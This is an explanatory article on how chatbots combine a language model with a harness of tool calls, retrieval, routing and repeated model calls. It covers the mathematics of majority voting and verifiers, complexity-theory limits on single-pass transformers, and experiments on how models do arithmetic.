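# How tools, retrieval and repeated model calls improve chatbots, and how much the underlying language model contributes

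## What happens between a question and a chatbot's reply

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one small piece at a time. Other software assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs a calculation or web search when the output calls for one, and often runs the model several times before the user sees anything. Companies keep changing both the models and this software, so an improvement in a chatbot's arithmetic, for example, could come from either.

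### Tokens, weights and the context window

The small pieces are called tokens, and each can be a whole word, part of a word, or a few digits. In *From Tokens To Agents*, a primer for researchers, Barolo (2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A model receives "strawberry" as one token or a few, not as ten separate letters, which Barolo says is why models until recently miscounted the r's in it.

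For any sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. In Barolo's illustration, after "The study found that", "participants" might get 8 per cent, "women" 6 and "men" 5, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The same process produces essays, code and requests for web searches.

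The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. In training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, a procedure measures the error, and small adjustments to the weights make the correct token more likely next time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes this process in unusual detail. The largest of the team's six models has about 379 billion weights, which take up 758 gigabytes, and the first stage of its training used 15.1 trillion tokens. After training, the weights stay fixed, even as the model answers users' questions. Two products therefore use the same model if they use the same weights.

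A model works only from its weights and the text in front of it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle in a single use. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, and 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages. The size of the window is partly a product decision. The same page lists an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 500,000 tokens in the chat app, 200,000 in the office-work product Cowork, and up to a million in the programming tool Claude Code.

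### New training changes the model, a new system prompt does not

Pre-training, which is training on ordinary text, produces a base model. A base model continues the pattern of the text it is given. It "does not answer you," as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training, puts it. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", since many web pages are lists of quiz questions.

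Post-training, meaning all the later training, turns this model that continues text into one that answers questions. *What Broke & Why* describes the usual sequence. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning then uses pairs of the model's own answers and makes the kind that people preferred more probable. The answers are often judged by a small network trained to predict human preferences, which can give flattering or padded answers scores that are too high. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Barolo credits this last method with the current "reasoning" models, which write reasoning tokens, text that works through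 a problem before the final answer.

Post-training changes a model's weights, and the K2 Team spent 13.3 days on it for its largest model. The team trained five versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. Each version acted in an environment such as a sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user, and a checking program scored the results. The team then merged the five into one set of weights. The merged model had trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software around it, so the team added a last round of fine-tuning on demonstrations to fix this.

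Developers can also train several quite different models from one base model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training does inside a model, uses OLMo 3 7B, whose developers trained three versions from a single base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base. Anyone who says the model under a chatbot has hardly changed should therefore specify whether they mean the base model or the model people use, because the weights in use can change a good deal while the base stays the same.

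A system prompt is text that the company writes and the surrounding software places before the user's messages. Anthropic publishes the core prompt for its apps, including two dated versions for the model Claude Opus 5 (on a French and an Indonesian page, though the prompts are in English). The 24 July version, in *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists Claude Fable 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the company's latest models. The 9 November version, in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 instead, adds a sentence about voice mode, and includes instructions to keep replies brief and avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly". Both versions give claude-opus-5 as the identifier developers use to request the model. Instructions like these can make a chatbot feel different overnight, and a user could easily mistake the result for a new model.

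The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a public archive of Claude's system prompts, counts two revisions to the Opus 4 prompt without a new version number in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the revisions do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software uses the models directly. A developer using the API can call Claude Opus 5 with a different system prompt or none.

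Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) draw the same boundary in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*. They count what a single training process learns as part of the model and anything else that transforms the text as part of the surrounding system, so even a cleverly worded prompt belongs to the system.

### The harness and its loop

The software around the model is called the harness, though some writers call it the scaffold. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, calls it again and decides when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, divides the harness's work into six jobs: turning outside information into usable input, choosing what enters the context window, running the loop of model calls, carrying out actions, storing state, and checking results.

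A model call is one request to the model and the text it returns. The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so in each call the harness has to send everything the model should take into account.

The first step in the loop is to assemble the input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, does this. The input opens with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. Each tool description is text that gives the tool's name, a sentence such as "Runs a shell command and returns its output", and the arguments the tool accepts. After these, the input contains details of the user's machine, the whole conversation so far, and the new message.

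Chat products add more text to the model's input. The software fills in the current date near the end of Claude's system prompt, a few words away from the statement that Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge stops in June 2026. If the user has switched on memory, the software also adds notes kept from earlier conversations. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about its input, the answer listed further blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that chats with web search turned on use unpublished versions of the prompt.

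The harness then calls the model and parses the output, which either is a message for the user or contains a tool call, a piece of structured text requesting some operation. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each tool call has an identifier, the name of the tool, and the input for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness, or a server on its behalf, executes the code or sends the query. The harness then appends the result to the conversation under the matching identifier and calls the model again with the longer input. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for its models.

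The loop normally stops when an output contains no tool call. It can also stop when the output reaches a length limit or the model refuses. Where Anthropic runs the searches itself, a cap on the number of rounds can pause the work. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, which may exhaust the context window, so Codex replaces the accumulated text with a shorter version once it passes a set size. Claude's apps do something similar with long chats.

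The loop also depends on the model, which has to name the right tool and fill in sensible arguments in a format that a program can parse. Developers train models to do this. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain standard tools, and says Claude uses these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, though it gives no figures for the difference. The K2 Team's extra round of fine-tuning was a response to the same kind of problem.

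### One request, traced

Suppose a user has been asking a chatbot about a publicly traded manufacturer, and then types, "What is 7,316 × 4,829, and has that company's share price risen today?" The chatbot has two tools, one that runs Python code and one that searches the web.

The harness assembles the system prompt with today's date, the two tool descriptions, any stored notes, the earlier messages and the new question. Without the earlier messages, the model could not tell which company "that company" means, and searching would not help.

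The first model call may produce some reasoning tokens before it returns a tool call with the identifier `call_1`, the tool name `run_code` and the input `print(7316 * 4829)`. The user sees none of this. The harness passes the input to a Python interpreter, which returns 35,328,964, and appends both the tool call and its result to the conversation. The model could have written out the product itself, token by token, but language models sometimes get long multiplications wrong that way, while the interpreter's arithmetic is exact.

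The input to the second model call is everything from the first plus those two new items, so it now contains the answer to half of the question. The model outputs another tool call, `call_2`, to `web_search`, with the manufacturer's name and "share price today" as the query. The harness runs the search and appends a few passages from the pages it found. In this example, one passage gives a price of 52.10, compared with 51.40 at the previous close.

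The third model call therefore has the product and both share prices in its input. It returns ordinary prose: "7,316 × 4,829 is 35,328,964, and yes, the shares are up about 1.4 per cent today, at 52.10." Because this output contains no tool call, the harness displays it and stops.

That makes three model calls and two tool runs for one visible reply. Anthropic's interface allows several tool calls in one output, so two model calls would have been enough if the model had requested the calculation and the search together. If the search had found only last week's price, a second search would have required a fourth model call. When Anthropic's servers run the searches, the developer may not see how many model calls were made, because the developer's program can send a single request and get a single response, with several rounds of model calls and searches in between.

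The reply combines contributions from the tools and the model. The interpreter computed the exact product, and the share price came from a web page. The model wrote the code, the query and the wording of the reply, and it had to extract the right number from the passages. Without the search tool, even a perfect model could not have supplied today's price, and a poor enough model would not have used the tools at all.

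### Other parts around the model

Many products have more machinery than this. A router decides which model, or which reasoning setting, handles a request, usually to save money or time and sometimes for safety. Anthropic sends some queries meant for Claude Fable to Claude Opus 5 instead, because Fable's abilities in areas like cybersecurity invite misuse; at Fable 5's launch the company put the share of affected sessions below 5 per cent on average. (The largest K2-Horizon model also does a kind of routing, activating 8 of 192 specialised sub-networks in most of its layers for each token. By Schiestle and Imbrie's test that mechanism is part of the model, since the sub-networks and the switch between them learn together in training.)

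Retrieval means finding documents or passages and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The web search above is one example. Another is Claude's "projects" feature, where the harness loads only the relevant parts of a collection of files when the whole collection is too large for the context window.

A harness can also attempt the same question several times and keep the best answer, chosen either by a vote among the answers or by a verifier. A verifier is anything that checks a candidate answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker, or another model call. Repeated attempts take more computation. Five independent attempts at the traced request would take about fifteen model calls.

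Filters check the model's input or output and can block it or add to it. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, while Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without those classifiers. In the chat apps, a classifier can also trigger a written reminder, which Anthropic adds to the conversation for the model to consider.

### Compound AI systems

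Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "compound AI system" in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a blog post from Berkeley's AI research group. They defined it as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", such as repeated model calls, retrievers and external tools. They used "AI model" to mean only the statistical model, for instance the network that predicts the next token. Their examples include AlphaCode 2, a Google system that generates up to a million candidate programs for one problem and then filters them, and the paid version of ChatGPT, which by then had a web browser, a Python interpreter and an image generator.

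They also argued that more and more of the best results came from systems, and that in many applications building a better system would improve results more than training a bigger model. In their hypothetical example, the best model solves 30 per cent of programming-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35 per cent. Sampling many programs from the existing model and testing each one might raise it to 80 per cent. The earlier AlphaCode work supports the example, but the percentages are only illustrative and don't show what chatbots in general would gain. Programming contests are a favourable case because a program can test the candidates automatically, whereas no such test exists for advice about a difficult landlord.

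Some techniques also move from the system into the model over time. In 2022 users got better answers from language models by including worked, step-by-step examples in the prompt, which is part of the system. OpenAI's o1 and later models learned in training to write out such steps unprompted. Schiestle and Imbrie treat this as part of a wider pattern in which developers first build a technique around a model and later train it into the weights. Someone measuring the two contributions would therefore attribute the gain to the system before the change and to the model afterwards.

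Researchers have ways to separate the gains that come from a chatbot's model from those that come from its harness, the software around the model. An ablation adds or removes one component and keeps the rest fixed. A fixed-harness comparison puts different models into the same harness. A no-tools score records how a model does on a benchmark without code execution, search or other tools. Guo and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck in these systems lies in the model, the harness, or how well the two fit together.

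## Why extra model calls can help: the theory

Every call to a model uses the same weights, so a second call is no more capable than the first. A harness can still get more out of many calls than out of one by comparing the answers, checking them, or giving each call a small piece of a larger job. These methods work only under certain conditions, and elementary probability is enough to find most of them.

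### Majority voting

Because the software draws tokens at random, a model can answer the same question differently on different calls. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each call independently gives the right one with probability p. The harness makes three calls and returns the majority answer. All three calls are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three can be the wrong one. The majority answer is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.6 that is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8 per cent.

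If n independent calls are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly k are right is given by the binomial formula, C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k calls out of n. Summing this over every k greater than n/2 gives the accuracy of a majority vote. At p = 0.6, the vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time with five calls and about 98 per cent with 101.

At p = 0.4, the same formula gives 35.2 per cent for three calls and 31.7 per cent for five, because voting favours the answer the model gives most often, even when that answer is wrong.

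The Marquis de Condorcet formalised this in 1785 for groups of people making a decision. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) splits his theorem into two parts: the majority becomes more accurate as voters join, and its accuracy approaches certainty as their number grows without limit. Both parts require voters to err independently and each be right more than half the time.

Voting over repeated calls can find the right answer even when most calls are wrong, as long as the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gets a sum right on 40 per cent of calls and spreads the other 60 per cent over dozens of different wrong numbers. A vote over enough calls will almost always pick the right number. If the wrong calls all make the same mistake, the vote will pick their wrong number instead. Voting therefore suits short answers with scattered errors. It is hard to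 apply to essays, because no two will match.

### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Because a model's p varies from question to question, extra votes can lower its overall accuracy. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a set of 500 multiple-choice fact-checking questions and took majority votes over 2 to 1,000 calls per question. As the number of calls grew, accuracy rose and then fell.

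The paper explains this by dividing the questions into easy and hard. A question is easy if the right answer is the model's most likely output, and hard if some wrong answer is more likely. On one easy question, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 67 per cent of the time. On one hard question, it gave the right answer 34 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. With enough votes, the harness will get the first question right and the second wrong almost every time.

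A made-up test shows how the two effects combine. Let 60 per cent of its questions be easy, with p = 0.85, and 40 per cent hard, with p = 0.4, and let every question have two possible answers. The binomial formula then gives these accuracies:

| Calls per question | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
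| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Extra calls soon stop improving accuracy on easy questions but keep lowering it on hard ones. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of calls, which gives 5.2 for this test, or five in practice. To use it, a developer must know the mix of easy and hard questions, which Chen and colleagues show can be estimated from a small sample with known answers. If the easy questions are only fairly easy and the hard ones very hard, accuracy can instead fall before it rises as calls are added.

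The same arithmetic applies to newer models than GPT-3.5. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, a large enough vote among its answers will pick that wrong answer, though this happens on fewer questions with a better model.

### Voters that fail together

A developer might try to avoid this by polling several different models, or one model with several different prompts, in the hope that they make different mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often the different models or prompts produce wrong answers to the same questions.

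*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of other models' answers, gives a formula for how much chance affects such a vote. If each of K voters has an error rate of ε, and the average correlation between two voters' errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K. If ρ is zero, the variance is inversely proportional to K, so chance matters less as voters are added. If ρ is 0.5, fifteen voters have the same variance as about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more voters cannot reduce the variance below that of two independent ones.

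*SLMJury*'s formula concerns variance, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the corresponding limit on accuracy. In its mathematical model, whether a voter is right depends partly on a factor common to all the voters, which one can think of as how misleading the question is, and partly on individual luck. Adding voters averages out the luck but not the common factor. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time and the common factor accounts for half of the variation, an unlimited number of votes reaches only 64.0 per cent, slightly less than three independent voters would achieve.

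Language models share many of their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a single model in three different ways to classify speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 per cent. If the three had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The actual vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best of the three.

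Different models can also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of all fifteen scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since the vote also gave the weakest models' answers the same weight as the strongest models' answers.

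### Picking one good answer out of many

If a model gives the right answer on only one call in twenty, a vote among the answers will usually select a wrong one, but a harness that could identify the right answer would need it to appear only once.

If each of n independent attempts is right with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 50, that is 92 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single attempt. This gain explains the appeal of systems like AlphaCode 2, which generate huge numbers of candidate programs.

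The 92 per cent figure assumes that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of being right on every problem. A model that always solves 5 per cent of the problems in a test and never solves the others also averages 5 per cent, but fifty attempts per problem won't raise its score. Very small chances also require many more attempts. At p = 0.001, fifty attempts include a right answer only about 5 per cent of the time.

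The user wants only one reply, and choosing among the fifty attempts at random brings the success rate back to 5 per cent. Gaining the other 87 percentage points requires a very good verifier, because nearly all the attempts it checks are wrong. Out of 1,000 attempts at p = 0.05, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones lets through 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about a third of the time. If the verifier rejects 99 per cent of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 84 per cent of the time. A proof checker, which checks every step of a formal proof, rejects nearly all wrong answers. A program's test suite falls somewhere in between, depending on how thorough the tests are.

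The Colombian law test shows that having a right answer among several can mean little without a way to pick it out. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But each question had four options, so at least one of fifteen random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Many questions have no test suite or proof checker. For these, a harness can ask a model to judge the candidate answers. This can help even if the judge is the same model that wrote them, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, solving an equation may take a page of work, but you can check the solution in one line by substituting it back in.

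Chen and colleagues also analysed a design of this sort, in which a model call acts as a judge, marking each answer right or wrong, and the harness then takes a vote among those marked right. The design succeeds when the right answer is the most common one in that vote. On the hard question above, 34 per cent of calls gave the right answer and 56 per cent gave the leading wrong one. Suppose the judge keeps 90 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. The right answer then remains on about 31 per cent of all calls and the leading wrong one on 22 per cent, so the vote picks the right answer. If the judge made the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, the vote would still pick the wrong one.

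Requiring several judges to agree can filter out more wrong answers than using one. If two judges each accept 10 per cent of wrong answers and err independently, both will accept only 1 per cent of them. But if each accepts 90 per cent of right answers, both will accept only 81 per cent of those. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies this trade-off for panels whose members share errors. It fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, and uses it to choose how many votes to require when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are not equally harmful.

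Shared errors limit panels of judges just as they limit voters. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels used three times as many model calls as the best single judge, but scored 89.61 per cent against the single judge's 89.55.

### How errors build up over a long task

An agent working on a large program may take a hundred steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99, all hundred succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

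Now suppose the harness checks each step as it happens, catches 90 per cent of the errors, and has those steps redone correctly. An error then remains in one step in 1,000, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Even if redone steps fail as often as any other step and the harness doesn't check them again, the success rate drops by less than one percentage point.

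The checks have to happen during the task. If the only check were a perfect one at the end, the harness would have to restart the whole task after each failure. A 100-step task would then take 2.7 full attempts on average, and a 1,000-step task would take about 23,000.

A better model can have the same effect as the check. A model that failed on one step in 1,000 would finish the hundred-step task 90 per cent of the time without any check. Someone who saw only the success rate rise from 37 to 90 per cent could not tell whether the developer had added a check or trained a more reliable model. The two reductions in the error rate also multiply, so the better model with the check would finish the task 99 per cent of the time.

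Real tasks are messier than this. Some errors show up later without any special check, such as when a program fails to run, and the agent can go back and fix them. Others stay in the context window, where later calls build on them. A check is most useful if it catches the errors the model actually makes. If an error comes from false information in the model's weights, a second call to the same model probably won't catch it.

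### Problems that one pass cannot solve

Voting and selection make a model more reliable at something it can already do some of the time. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove that a harness can also combine very simple model calls into a computation that no model of a certain kind could carry out alone. The proof depends on one unproved but widely believed assumption and uses three classes of problems from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or circuitry a problem needs as its input grows.

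AC0 and TC0 are classes of problems, defined by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of bits into an answer, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a depth that stays the same as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An AC0 circuit can detect whether any bit in a long string is 1, but not whether most of them are. TC0 circuits can detect both because they also have gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

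A transformer, the type of network inside nearly all language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others had already shown that TC0 circuits can simulate such a network, under standard assumptions about the precision of its numbers. Therefore, no transformer of fixed depth can solve a problem outside TC0 in a single pass for inputs of every length.

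The third class, NL, contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, if the program is allowed to guess. The answer counts as yes if at least one sequence of guesses leads to yes.

The standard example is deciding whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. A guessing program picks each turn at random and has to remember little more than the current junction, which takes twenty bits on a map with a million junctions. Complexity theorists call this problem directed reachability. It is as hard as any problem in NL because a simple translation turns every other NL problem into it, so if TC0 circuits could solve reachability, they could solve everything in NL.

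Gai and colleagues give the model only a trivial part of this problem. The map is a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each junction, and the model answers questions such as "Does a street lead directly from A to C?" Each answer requires looking up one entry, which even an AC0 circuit can do. The harness keeps a list of the junctions reached so far and selects the next question.

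Take five junctions, A to E, with streets from A to C, C to D, D to B and E to B. To find out whether a driver can get from A to B, the harness first checks for a street from A to each other junction and finds only the one to C. It then checks for streets from C to the junctions it has not yet reached, and finds one to D. Finally, it checks for a street from D to B and finds one, which completes a route after eight look-ups. This procedure is breadth-first search, and for N junctions it never needs more than N² look-ups.

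The theorem compares this harness with a model that receives the whole map and has to answer by itself. If NL is not contained in TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly for every map. This holds even if the model reasons before answering, as long as the number of reasoning tokens grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

If the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model still can't do anything that a TC0 circuit could not. For an input of a million bits, the logarithm is about 20. A model that wrote 20 tokens from a vocabulary of two could produce only about a million different texts, and a circuit could check them all in parallel with a little extra depth. With a realistic vocabulary the number of texts is far larger, but it still grows as a fixed power of the input's length, so the argument still holds.

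Nobody seems to have proved the assumption yet, although AI has settled several famous questions in complexity theory this year. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes the result that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory, but this result does not decide whether NL lies inside TC0. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

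The theorem doesn't apply to a model whose reasoning can grow long enough, because such a model could write out the breadth-first search itself. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the theorem leaves much unsettled about chatbots. Long reasoning is also a loop, since the network runs again for every token, but it stores intermediate results in the model's own output instead of in the harness. Majority voting cannot replace this loop. Gai and colleagues cite a proof by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which also rests on a standard conjecture, that one long chain of reasoning can solve a route-finding problem that a majority vote over many short chains cannot, since none of the short chains builds on another.

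Larger models can also avoid the theorem's limit in practice. The theorem applies to a network of fixed depth and a map that grows indefinitely, but real maps are finite. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve reachability if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input size, so doubling the size of the map requires only a few more layers. In Gai and colleagues' training experiments, larger models often caught up with smaller ones that had a harness.

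The theorem also doesn't establish anything about typical cases. A model that fails on some maps may still be right on nearly all the maps people ask about.

The harness in the proof also handles most of the reasoning, and a few lines of ordinary code could read the table without a model. Gai and colleagues intend the junctions to stand for states of an argument and the streets for valid steps between them. A language model can often judge whether a step is valid, which ordinary code usually cannot do. But the model will sometimes judge wrongly, while the look-ups in the proof are always right. A search over 100 junctions can take up to 10,000 look-ups. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about ten of those would be wrong, and reporting a single street that does not exist can be enough to produce a false route.

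## Experiments with calculators and code execution

Arithmetic is a good test of how much a tool adds to a language model because earlier models often got it wrong, a Python interpreter gets it right, and a program can check every answer. In the traced request, the model only had to write the expression, and the interpreter multiplied 7,316 by 4,829. The best models of late 2026 can usually do that multiplication without an interpreter, so how much the tool adds depends heavily on the date of the experiment.

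### Why long numbers are hard for a language model

Before a number reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and tokenizers differ in where they split it. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three counted from the left. Written without commas, 6417250 becomes 641, 725 and 0, and 5138604 becomes 513, 860 and 4. Their sum, 11555854, becomes 115, 558 and 54, none of which is the sum of the two tokens in the same position. Here, grouping from the right would make every token in the answer such a sum, because 6 + 5 = 11, 417 + 138 = 555 and 250 + 604 = 854. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found that grouping from the right made OpenAI's models of the time up to 20 per cent more accurate.

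Bie and colleagues gave seven models and model configurations pairs of random numbers to add, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three, so that the numbers divided evenly into three-digit tokens. One common mistake was to add the numbers as if one of them were shifted to the side. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 usually shifted it by three digits, the length of a full token. Models that give every digit its own token made more of these mistakes overall, typically shifting the number by one digit.

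Another kind of error arises because a language model that answers directly has to write the leftmost digit first, whereas people add from the right and carry to the left. The first digit can depend on the last column, since 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999 but 44,444 + 55,556 is 100,000. Bie and colleagues found many errors next to columns that add up to 9 or 10, where the model either carried a 1 too early or failed to carry it. Sliding and these carrying errors together account for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's.

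About a fifth of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10. For several models, carry errors occur roughly as if each of these columns had the same independent chance of going wrong. The risk of an error therefore grows with the length of the sum, as it does with the length of an agent task.

Multiplication is harder than addition because the carries are larger. When two numbers are added by hand, the carry is never more than 1, but *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) points out that in 99 × 99 the tens column comes to 170, so 17 is carried to the next column. Multiplying two four-digit numbers also means combining sixteen one-digit products, and a model that answers at once has nowhere to write them down. In an experiment described in the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, researchers trained small models of two to twelve layers on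 four-digit multiplication in the standard way. All of them scored below 1 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the models could not store intermediate results and retrieve them later.

Reasoning tokens provide that storage, but the model can still make a mistake at any step. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the small model Qwen3-8B working out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

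### What researchers found inside the models

Bolton and colleagues review several interpretability studies of arithmetic, which examine a network's internal activity to work out how it reaches an answer. One from 2024 found that models represent numbers partly as combinations of waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers can record the last digit, one that repeats every two can record whether the number is odd or even, and a very slow wave can record its rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark later described the representation as a helix, on which a number's position gives its size and its place in repeating cycles. The models they studied added two numbers by combining their helices. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a number like 347 as a single token.

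Other work suggests a less orderly process. Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic to a small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the problem, such as an input within a certain range, and makes certain answers more likely. They called this a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that disabling these neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities largely intact.

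None of this resembles the right-to-left carrying taught in school, and *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several studies that found no such procedure in large pretrained models. In its own experiment, a small transformer trained on multiplication, with separators in the text, developed an explicit internal record of carries. Large models may therefore lack such a record because of their training data, which never required systematic carrying. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determined whether the wave-like representation appeared reliably.

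Models' wrong answers offer some evidence about how they multiply. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems without letting them write out any reasoning. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even as it should have been 92.7 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent by chance. This is what one would expect if the model got the answer's rough size and the digit's parity right but not the exact digit. But the pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, which got far fewer problems right. Most of this research concerns small models answering in one pass, so it is weak evidence of how a frontier model multiplies when it can write out its work.

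### From calculator annotations to short programs

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained language models to use a calculator. Their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems with written solutions. They added annotations to the solutions used for training, so that a line calculating 68 − 18 also contained "68-18=50" inside double angle brackets. The trained models then wrote such annotations themselves. When a model reached the equals sign in an annotation, the software evaluated the expression in Python and used the result instead of the tokens the model would have produced.

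Cobbe and colleagues trained all their models to use a calculator and reported no run without it, so their results don't show how much it helps, although people sometimes cite them as early evidence of this. When they made a model with 6 billion weights give its answer directly, with no written steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent. This also removed the calculator, because the calculator annotations sit inside the steps.

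In 2022 researchers began having models write whole programs instead of annotated sentences. One of the GSM8K problems concerns Mrs. Lim, who got 68 gallons of milk from her cows yesterday morning and 82 in the evening. This morning she got 18 gallons fewer than yesterday morning. After selling some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon, she has 24 gallons left. How much did she earn? A model can turn this into four lines of Python:

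```python
yesterday = 68 + 82
this_morning = 68 - 18
sold = yesterday + this_morning - 24
print(sold * 3.50)
```

The interpreter prints 616.0. The model had to work out that "fewer than yesterday morning" refers to 68, that the 24 gallons were never sold, and that the price applies to the rest. If it had subtracted 18 from the evening's 82 gallons instead, the interpreter would have printed 665.0 without reporting an error.

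*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used this method with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, Codex with this method scored 15 percentage points higher than PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model that reasoned in words. The two systems differed in both model and method, so we can't attribute all 15 points to the interpreter. Program of Thoughts, a similar method that Wenhu Chen and colleagues published in the same month, scored about 12 per cent higher on average than reasoning in words.

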